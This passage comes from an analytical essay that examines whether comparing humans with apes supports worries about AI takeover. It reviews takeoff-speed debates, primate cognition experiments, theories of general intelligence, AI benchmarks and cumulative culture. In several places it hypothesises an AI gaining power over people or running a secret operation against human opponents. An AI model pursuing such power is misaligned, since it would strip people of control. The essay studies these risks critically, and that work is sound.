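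This is a good argument against the idea that the benefits of intelligence fell sharply during human evolution. But natural selection depends on how many offspring survive, while the analogy with AI is about power. If slightly cleverer people win more allies and mates than their neighbours, selection will favour larger brains generation after generation, even if the group as a whole gains little control over its surroundings. High returns in offspring are therefore only indirect evidence that a given gain in thinking ability lets an agent achieve much more.

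The evidence also has a selection problem, which Yudkowsky himself lists. On a planet where intelligence never evolved, nobody would be around to notice. People were bound to find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet, however unlikely that was, so their existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

### Gains that happen only once

Yudkowsky discusses at length the objection that the human advantage came from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets them pass on what they learn. The more these two factors explain the Moon landing, the less of it can be credited to the individual brain. If most of the gain came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, an AI with a better brain would not get the same gain over humans, who already have that ability.

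An obvious answer is that the brain and culture depended on each other. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees with computer links that pass skills directly from one brain to another, and doubts they would understand linear algebra even in a million years. He suggests that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and badly compared with thousands of copies of Einstein who could share their thoughts directly, as copies of an AI might.

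But the first small step across a threshold can bring a larger gain than everything after it. Suppose a civilisation's achievements depend on how much thinking its members can combine. A hundred million people who share nothing would then achieve little more than one person alone, while a thousand people who share even 1% of what they learn may achieve more than the hundred million. Going from 1% to 99% would help further, but it needn't transform their position again. Yudkowsky objects that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, which is odd if the main benefit came at the start.

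Yudkowsky concludes that humans probably did cross some important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that these were the last. That seems reasonable, especially given the advantages that software has over brains, but the argument from those advantages doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees. He also concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

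The comparison with chimpanzees only partly supports the premise that humans control other apes because humans are more intelligent. Better brains were very probably necessary, since no other ape has built up technology in the same way. But humans and chimpanzees differ in brain, language, population size and accumulated knowledge, so comparing the two species can't show how much each difference contributed to human power. People with brains like today's also had little of that power for most of their history.

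### Christiano's reply about what selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the most influential reply, *Takeoff Speeds*, in 2018. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects it to be gradual, meaning that the world economy will have doubled over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast.

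Christiano accepts that human abilities rose quickly, but he attributes this to a change in what natural selection favoured. For most of the history of apes, he argues, selection favoured whatever helped an individual animal survive and reproduce, not the ability to make technology or build up culture. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at passing on knowledge may have gained nothing from it. Chimpanzees are therefore much worse at these things than an animal with their brains could be. When conditions changed and such skills began to help individuals survive and reproduce, the human line improved quickly because there was so much easy progress to make.

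AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a small change would make a model much better at writing software or doing research, a company has a strong reason to look for it now and sell the result. On this account, easy improvements don't build up in large numbers, and AI should become powerful through many systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. People would see mediocre AI scientists before brilliant ones and have at least some time to react.

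The reply has met with several objections. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay published soon afterwards, argues that natural selection works in small steps, so if those steps produced a sudden rise in ability, there must be places where a small change in design brings a large change in what a mind can do. Developers who train AI by gradual adjustment and aim for ability seem more likely to find such places than natural selection, which favoured other traits. The essay also points out that developers select for intelligence indirectly, using substitutes that are easier to measure, such as scores on particular tasks.

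One commenter on the essay defended Christiano by distinguishing the speed of a search from the shape of the space being searched. If selection for general intelligence began late, the abrupt rise marks when it began, and progress after that may have been smooth, though fast by evolutionary standards. The commenter concluded that human evolution "doesn't tell us much one way or the other" about AI. This seems right to me as far as the fossil and genetic records go, because they don't show when selection for these abilities began.

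### Ngo's doubts and Shah's answer

In 2020, Ngo assessed Christiano's reply by breaking it into two questions. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that AI developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their systems. He warned that both questions were hard to make precise.

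Ngo considered three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 40% probability to the explanation that the beginnings of culture aren't much use until an animal is good at other things, which fits Lewis and Laland's model of copying errors. He gave 45% to the explanation that culture would have helped but was hard for natural selection to favour, which suits Christiano's view best. For example, language is useless to the first animal that has it, and a listener has to trust the speaker. He gave the remaining 15% to the explanation that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

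Ngo noted that whole fields can overlook a good idea for years, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks after a critical book appeared in 1969. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the networks they train. They may want an ability but have no way to specify it, so they train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the ability develops. In that case, their intentions would give them less of an advantage over natural selection than Christiano supposes.

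A reader pointed out that Christiano's argument seems to need a "yes" to both questions. On Ngo's figures, the probability of that is only about 15% if the answers are independent. Ngo replied that he wasn't confident enough in his breakdown of the problem to change his mind much. Other readers noticed that a "yes" about animals could support either side. If a small change would have given chimpanzees culture, a small change might also transform an AI, unless developers have already made that change. The argument therefore depends mostly on the question about developers.

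Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. In Shah's view, whether progress is gradual depends on what developers select for, not on whether they are cleverer than natural selection. He compared evolution to his own studies. Suppose he spends years learning physics and then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. He will pick it up quickly because physics has given him the background, and a graph of his ability in algebra will show a sudden jump. It would be odd to call the flat part of the graph an oversight, since he wasn't trying to learn algebra. Shah would expect gradual progress even from developers as poor at finding improvements as natural selection is, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

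Shah and Ngo disagree most clearly about a thought experiment of Ngo's, in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more gradually than human ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the human one. Nobody can run the experiment, and the answer can't be read from the chimpanzee genome, which is the result of one line's evolution and doesn't show what different selection would have produced.

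### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, went further in his 2023 essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas, while the training meant to align its aims with human wishes fails to keep up. People who expect it often cite human evolution as a precedent.

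Pope objects that human abilities jumped because culture removed a severe bottleneck in passing on what individuals learn. A brain learns an enormous amount during a lifetime, but genes pass on almost none of it. Before culture, each generation had to start again nearly from nothing, and the species improved only as fast as natural selection changed the brain's starting design. Once people could teach one another, each generation could add to what earlier ones had learned, and human abilities began to grow far faster than genes could change.

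AI developers have never worked under that bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models and keep what those models learn, rather than training millions of tiny models and keeping only a slightly better starting design. Pope therefore argues that AI has already had the benefit that culture brought to humans, so there is no reason to expect a second jump from the same cause.

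This reply is the strongest in one respect, because Pope identifies a mechanism and checks whether AI has it. It is less decisive about future AI. Models still lose what they work out during a task unless they record it or developers use it in later training, so a better way to keep and share such discoveries could remove a real bottleneck. Pope also allows that AI could take off quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or seeking out the training data that would improve them most. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is far more direct evidence about that possibility than the chimpanzee genome.

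## Apes and children on the same tests: whether intelligence is one scale

Researchers have also given apes and humans the same tasks, and humans don't always do better. If intelligence were a single scale with humans well above chimpanzees, one would expect humans to do better at nearly everything that takes thought. Premises 2 and 3 of the ape argument both rely on the phrase "more intelligent", and if there is no single scale, someone has to explain what the phrase means.

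### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. None of the participants had seen the tasks before.

The researchers tested two explanations of what is special about human thinking. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes people better at every kind of mental work, so children should lead by about the same margin on all the tasks. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved particular skills for communicating with and learning from other people, and they learn most of their other abilities from their group. In that case, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but only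 match them, roughly, on physical ones.

The physical tasks included keeping track of food hidden under moving cups, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach a reward. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

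| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, and the children scored twice as high on the social ones, much as the cultural hypothesis predicts. But the two groups differed widely on some of the physical tasks. In the stick task, 74% of chimpanzees got the reward, compared with 23% of children. Children were better at inferring from a noise where the food was, scoring 85% to the chimpanzees' 61%.

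The size of the social gap depends heavily on social learning, which the researchers measured with just three trials. Without those trials, children would average about 20 percentage points higher than chimpanzees on the other two social scales, compared with 38 points in the full results. Children would still have a clear lead, but chimpanzees would no longer look only half as capable. The children also did better on most of the causality tasks, so Herrmann and colleagues raise a different explanation, that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

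There are reasons to be careful with the tie on the physical tasks. Most of these tasks let a participant choose between two or three places, so an animal could score 33% or 50% by guessing, which leaves less room for a difference to show. Monkeys also do surprisingly well. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of apes. A later paper is titled *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. These skills may be widespread among clever animals, or the tasks may be too easy to separate a chimpanzee from a baboon. If the tasks are too easy, the tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that the two think equally well about physical things.

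The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. An educated adult would presumably get almost every physical task right. The experiment therefore measures what human children start with. Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. The history of Stone Age humans is a better test of how much power social learning brings.

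### Ayumu and the numerals

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, became famous for beating adult humans at a memory game. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). In the game, five numerals appeared in scattered positions, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

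The researchers showed the numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too short for a person to move their eyes around the screen. Nine university students did much worse as the time got shorter, and succeeded on well under half of the trials at 210 milliseconds. Ayumu got about 80% right at all three durations. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

Ayumu had completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had a single session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the same task, and both reached Ayumu's level. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the game online, and about 170 people played it. On five numerals at the shortest display time, 66 players came within five percentage points of Ayumu's score. This version was easier because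 the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps, so a player could work out the last one by elimination.

People did far worse with more numerals. In 2,347 online attempts at nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded 75 times, and the best player got 18% right. Matsuzawa has reported that chimpanzees got 80% right with eight numerals. In another version, nine numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. Ayumu got over 80% right on this version after looking for about two-thirds of a second, and as of 2014 nobody had shown that a human could match him. So the original comparison was unfair, but at least one chimpanzee may still be better than people at taking in many positions at a glance.

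That would not mean that chimpanzees have better memories in general. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reviewed the evidence on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*. They concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, compared with about seven for human adults, and perform like a child of four or five. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a study that suggests a larger capacity. Chimpanzees had to search a set of boxes without returning to any they had already chosen. The best ones remembered at least four choices, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Ranking whole minds on a single scale will be even harder if researchers can't agree on which species has the better working memory, or by how much.

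Matsuzawa suspects that human ancestors lost some of this rapid visual memory as their brains made room for language. Roberts and Quillinan tested a related idea, that people do badly because they can't help thinking about what the numerals mean. When they replaced the numerals with colours, arrows and invented symbols, players did worse. This result doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't rule it out either, because unfamiliarity with the replacements could explain the worse performance.

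### A game of left and right

Matsuzawa and several economists found another apparent advantage for chimpanzees, this time in a competitive game. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which two players each press Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. The Matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ.

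Game theory's benchmark for such games is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose the Matcher gets three pieces of food for a match on Left but only one for a match on Right. If the Matcher always pressed Left, a Mismatcher who noticed would always press Right and win every time. In equilibrium, the Mismatcher presses Right 75% of the time. The Matcher then expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 pieces from Left and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from Right, and gains nothing by preferring either. The Matcher presses each button half the time, because the Mismatcher's rewards are the same on both sides. Changing the Matcher's rewards therefore changes only the Mismatcher's equilibrium strategy.

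The chimpanzees came very close to this odd prediction. The theory predicts that the Mismatcher will press Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games, and the chimpanzees pressed it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Martin and colleagues also had people in Japan and in Bossou, a village in Guinea, play the third game. The people's choices were on average 13.5 percentage points away from the equilibrium, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees.

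The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only the first 400. Motivation doesn't seem to explain it either, since the people in Bossou, who played for high stakes, did about as well as the people in Japan, who played for none. But the chimpanzees had used touch screens in earlier experiments, and they played against their own mothers or children, while the people played against strangers. The people also weren't told what their opponents could win and weren't allowed to talk.

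Playing close to the equilibrium is also not always the best strategy against a real opponent, because a player can earn more by exploiting the opponent's habits, such as pressing Left too often. It is fair to conclude that chimpanzees are very good at adjusting to an opponent in a simple, repeated contest. Martin and colleagues point out that chimpanzees compete with one another constantly, whereas people rely much more on cooperation and language, neither of which the experiment allowed.

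### Whether species share a general factor

Despite these exceptions, there might still be one underlying ability that makes some species better at most tasks. Psychologists have long debated something similar about people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, called *g*. They treat each test score as the sum of two parts:

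score = (how much the test depends on *g*) × (the person's *g*) + everything specific to that test

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that *g* typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in people's scores. They find good evidence for a similar factor in mice, where it explains 30–40%. The results for chimpanzees conflict. A reanalysis of the scores from Herrmann's tasks found no single factor in either chimpanzees or children, but Hopkins and colleagues (2014) found one when they gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly different version of the tasks.

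However, a factor that explains differences within one species can't rank different species. Fitter swimmers may be faster at every stroke, and fitter cyclists on every road, but that doesn't put swimmers and cyclists on one scale. To rank species, researchers need a factor that explains differences between them, which Burkart and colleagues call *G*.

The main evidence for *G* comes from Deaner and colleagues, who in 2006 combined the results of nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, from lemur-like animals to great apes. Some groups did consistently better than others, and the great apes did best. Burkart and colleagues write that *G* correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings (their summary table gives this as 85% of the variance, which is a different measure). In 2007, Deaner and colleagues found that a species' overall brain size predicted its *G* better than the usual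 measure, which adjusts for body size. Reader and colleagues (2011) used different evidence, counting published reports of behaviours such as innovation, tool use and deception in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the differences, and it agreed well with Deaner and colleagues' *G*.

This is fairly good evidence that one can roughly rank non-human primates. But neither study included humans, and Deaner's included no social tasks, where toddlers differed most from apes. Placing humans on the same scale, and then AI much further along it, extends the scale well beyond the data.

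There is also evidence against *G*. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici and colleagues reanalysed individual scores from seven primate species, including all the great apes, on 17 tasks and found that no single factor explained them. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisy and that these species may be too similar for *G* to show. Noise is a real problem because researchers in this field often test each animal only once. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested 43 great apes every two weeks for a year and a half. Differences between individuals were mostly stable and several abilities were correlated, though the test of quantities measured individual differences poorly.

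Other critics question what a general factor would mean even if every study found one. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of an animal. Arden and Zietsch (2017) replied to Burkart with *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others develop. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that *g* describes a population of test-takers and doesn't measure how general any one mind is. A high *g* score among humans therefore doesn't give a position on a scale that could also include an AI.

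### Kelly's and Chollet's objections

Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless comes from *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the best-known statement of the view that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Kelly argues that each animal or machine has its own mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. He also expects that a mind that does everything will usually be worse at any one thing than a specialist.

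The ape experiments support Kelly's first point. Chimpanzees beat children at using a stick, Ayumu may beat everyone at a certain kind of visual memory, and a single score can't represent these differences. The point about trade-offs is less convincing for machines. If language did displace visual memory in human ancestors, one likely reason is limited room in the skull, and computers don't have that limit. An AI can also use a separate program for chess or arithmetic.

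*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across some range of tasks, taking account of what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. On this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of practice games may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Ayumu's case shows why comparisons have to account for practice. Once people had practised too, the scores on five numerals no longer showed that chimpanzees were better.

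Chollet's definition could in principle produce a single ranking, but only after someone has chosen the range of tasks, and a different choice might change the order. It also measures how efficiently a system learns, while the ape argument depends more directly on how capable the system becomes. A machine that needed a thousand human lifetimes of practice to learn military strategy would be inefficient by Chollet's standard, but it would still be dangerous to its opponents if it ended up better than every general. Efficiency matters more in situations that nobody can practise for. An AI's first real attempt to gain power over people would probably be one of these, so Chollet's measure is still relevant to the danger.

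### Ranking minds by what brings power

Carlsmith compares a mansion with a shack to answer the claim that things with many qualities can't be ranked. If the mansion is better in every respect, it ranks higher whatever the buyer cares about. If the shack is closer to work, the ranking depends on how much the buyer minds a long commute. Most people would still choose the mansion, but they might disagree about whether a mansion is better than a good flat in the city centre.

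Chimpanzees beat humans at a few things, as the shack beats the mansion on length of journey, so humans aren't better in every respect. But being able to plan a road or teach someone to build a rifle gives a species a great deal of power to decide what happens to another, and remembering nine numerals at a glance gives it hardly any. This is also the best way to understand Russell's answer to Kelly, that chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Human power shows that the many dimensions of intelligence don't protect a species that is behind on the ones that matter, though it doesn't show that intelligence is one scale.

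Carlsmith's main argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", and he invites readers who dislike the word to substitute a list of abilities. The AI in his first premise could be hopeless at everything except some set of tasks that bring power. The premise isn't circular, because he names such tasks beforehand and someone can test whether an AI falls short on them. In a footnote, he suggests that his more general worry about playing with fire may require machines that replace human thinking more completely than this.

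### The uneven abilities of current AI

Current AI systems are at least as uneven as Kelly would expect. ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's organisation ARC Prize, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. As with the apes, the result depends a good deal on how examiners run the test.

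The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

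Fable 5.2 solved 79% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles but matched a professional on only 41% of ordinary paid commissions. The two tests have no common unit, so these scores don't show that it is twice as good at puzzles as at paid work. It may fall short on commissions partly because a project has many steps. If a system does each of ten steps acceptably 90% of the time, and one bad step spoils the job, it will succeed on only about 35% of jobs (0.9 to the tenth power). This is only an illustration, since real systems can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows how a fairly small weakness can have a large effect.

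The same reasoning applies to gaining power over people. An AI could surpass every human scientist and still be unable to run a long, secret operation against opponents who adapt. If it needs several abilities together, its weakest one may decide whether it succeeds. This is a reason to doubt that superhuman results in one field mean a takeover is close. It is less reassuring about the longer term, because both scores have risen very quickly and an AI can surpass people at every ability that matters while still being much better at some than at others.

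The ape argument therefore doesn't need a single scale, but two of its premises need rewording. Premise 2 becomes the claim that humans control other apes largely because they are better at particular things, such as planning, communicating, learning from one another and developing technology. Premise 3 becomes the claim that AI may come to exceed humans at the abilities that bring power over people, by enough to overcome human resistance. Without a common scale, the original wording, "by a comparable margin", has no clear meaning, and it is hard to draw a line like Yudkowsky's from the village idiot to Einstein and mark AI's place on it.

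The comparison with apes gives less support to the reworded argument. A large lead on a single scale of intelligence might have similar effects whoever held it, but without such a scale, what gave humans power over chimpanzees may be quite different from what would give an AI power over humans. Toddlers were furthest ahead of chimpanzees at learning from others. People can already do that, so an AI would have to gain power over them in some other way, perhaps by being fast and easy to copy, as software is.

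## Stone Age humans: modern brains with little power

People with brains about as large as ours lived for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, built a city or wrote anything down. For most of that time they lived in small bands and hunted with spears. If individual intelligence were enough to give humans control over other animals, as premise 2 of the ape argument can seem to imply, that control should have come much sooner.

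The dates for tools and ornaments in this table come from Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012).

| Years ago | What appears |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*; older human species make wooden spears and hearths |
| 90,000–65,000 | Barbed bone points, shell ornaments and abstract art in Africa |
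| 45,000–35,000 | Larger, more standardised toolkits with needles, drills and throwing sticks |
| About 12,000 | Farming |
| About 5,000 | Writing |

Early human brains may not have been quite modern. Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after it had reached its present size. A late improvement in the brain could explain why art and complex tools appeared, but not why they later disappeared. According to *The Acheulean Handaxe*, many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. A better brain also wouldn't explain why people in several distant regions took up farming within a few thousand years of one another. The warmer, steadier climate after the ice age is a more likely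 reason.

The delay weakens premise 2 less than it seems to. Suppose that what people can do doubles every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years it has grown about a millionfold, but half of that growth came in the last 10,000 years and 94% in the last 40,000. Someone who saw only the first 150,000 years would think little was happening. So intelligence could have been increasing what people could do from the beginning, provided that something preserved each small gain until the next one.

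### Learning from other people

Cumulative culture preserved the gains. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of the view that it explains human success better than individual brainpower does. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept in *The cultural niche* (2011) that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

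Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. A winter coat required caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and thread made from sinew. Women sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. A family also needed a snow house with an entrance tunnel below floor level, and a stone lamp that burned seal fat. Without the lamp, they would have had no way to melt ice for drinking water.

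People can follow such practices without knowing why they work. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, cite Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. Cyanide can do harm over years in amounts too small to taste, so a clever cook who tried the root, noticed nothing wrong and skipped the tedious steps would slowly poison the family.

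Stranded explorers provide a rough test of what intelligence can do without this inheritance. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, food for three years and "an extensive library". Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd writes in *Culture*. Half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

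In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that the Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then tried to live on nardoo. According to the National Museum of Australia, the plant contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the Yandruwandha removed by careful preparation, but Burke and Wills ate the plant raw. Both men died. A relief party found their companion John King living with the Yandruwandha.

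Factors other than a lack of local skills may have contributed to these disasters. Scurvy and possibly lead poisoning had weakened Franklin's men, and Boyd and colleagues themselves describe the central Arctic as unproductive and its Inuit groups as small. More than a hundred sailors on one stretch of coast might have gone hungry even with Inuit skills, whereas Amundsen had only six companions. The Australian case is clearer because Burke and Wills had the food and lacked only the method for preparing it.

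The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland show that local people can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, so they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered these tools, but nobody could make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. Their intelligence is very unlikely to have fallen in the 1820s and recovered in the 1860s.

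### How small copying errors add up

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but Lewis and Laland think they have so little culture mainly because they copy less accurately than humans do. A simplified example shows why accuracy could matter. Suppose one person in each generation can build a kayak and teaches one apprentice, who learns the skill properly with probability *p*. The skill dies out the first time an apprentice fails to learn it, which happens on average at attempt 1/(1 − *p*).

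| Chance that each copying succeeds | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 55% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the chance of copying a skill successfully from 90% to 95% doubles the skill's average life, though the same five-point gain hardly helps a poor copier. With two independent apprentices in each generation, the skill disappears only if both fail, so the improvement from 90% to 95% quadruples its average life, from 100 generations to 400.

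The longer a skill lasts, the more chances people have to improve it or combine it with another. Lewis and Laland simulated this process in a group that starts with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents a skill from scratch, combines two skills, modifies one, or loses one. The rate of loss represents how inaccurately skills are copied. When losses made up more than half of all steps, the group sometimes had no culture. At 50%, a little culture built up, and at 40%, far more did. Taken separately, the rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became, and the rate of combination explained 30%. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

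The threshold at one half is not very surprising, because any group that loses skills more often than it gains them will eventually have none left. Lewis and Laland did find that loss mattered most when they varied the four rates independently. But they also say that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy, so their model can show only that a small improvement in copying could have set off human culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which uses a different model, also finds a threshold, at a fidelity of about 85%, or close to 100% if the animals start out learning mostly by themselves.

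Human power would then result from a fairly small mental difference, as Yudkowsky's side of the takeoff debate might hope. But that difference would be in how well people learn from one another, which is where toddlers had the greatest advantage over apes.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich's most famous and most disputed case is Tasmania. According to Archaeology Magazine's *First People Arrived in Tasmania 41,000 Years Ago*, people reached it about 41,000 years ago, when they could walk there from Australia. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishhooks or nets. Their ancestors had made bone tools,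 which became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had vanished by about 3,000 years ago.

Henrich blames the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include one of these. In each generation:

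change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel. That takes about 83 learners for an easy skill with *α* = 5*β*, and about 616 for a harder one with *α* = 7*β*. An isolated group of 300 would keep improving at the first skill and slowly lose the second, even though its members were as intelligent as anyone else.

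Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmanian history. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. They also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and only two of those studies found the effect Henrich predicts. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, the effect would disappear.

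Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the effect returns, more slowly, if people sometimes copy the most successful. They added that the studies counted members of a population, whereas the theory concerns how many people share information, which may include neighbours. Experimental results are also mixed. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes several experiments in which larger or partly connected groups built up better solutions. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people making paper planes improved over the generations when they could learn from one earlier maker but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember.

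Vaesen and colleagues make the stronger case about Tasmania, since a group that could still build canoes had hardly lost the ability to pass on difficult skills. Henrich and colleagues now say that little in the theory depends on this case. The more basic claim, that people rely on knowledge they could not have discovered alone, doesn't depend on Tasmania.

### Grace's Stone Age genius

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, uses this claim against the short version of the ape argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob's power probably came from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of other people over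 thousands of years. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordination that Alice never had.

Grace concludes that we should not expect a machine only as smart as one person to do much by itself. A machine somewhat smarter than a person may also be no match for an organisation. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, did not make the remaining work quick.

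The comparison of Alice and Bob changes the society but doesn't consider more drastic changes to the mind. Just as a chimpanzee could use almost none of Bob's technology, a much more intelligent mind might do far more with it than Bob can. Grace also mentions an exception in a footnote. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, humanity can't either, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of them at once.

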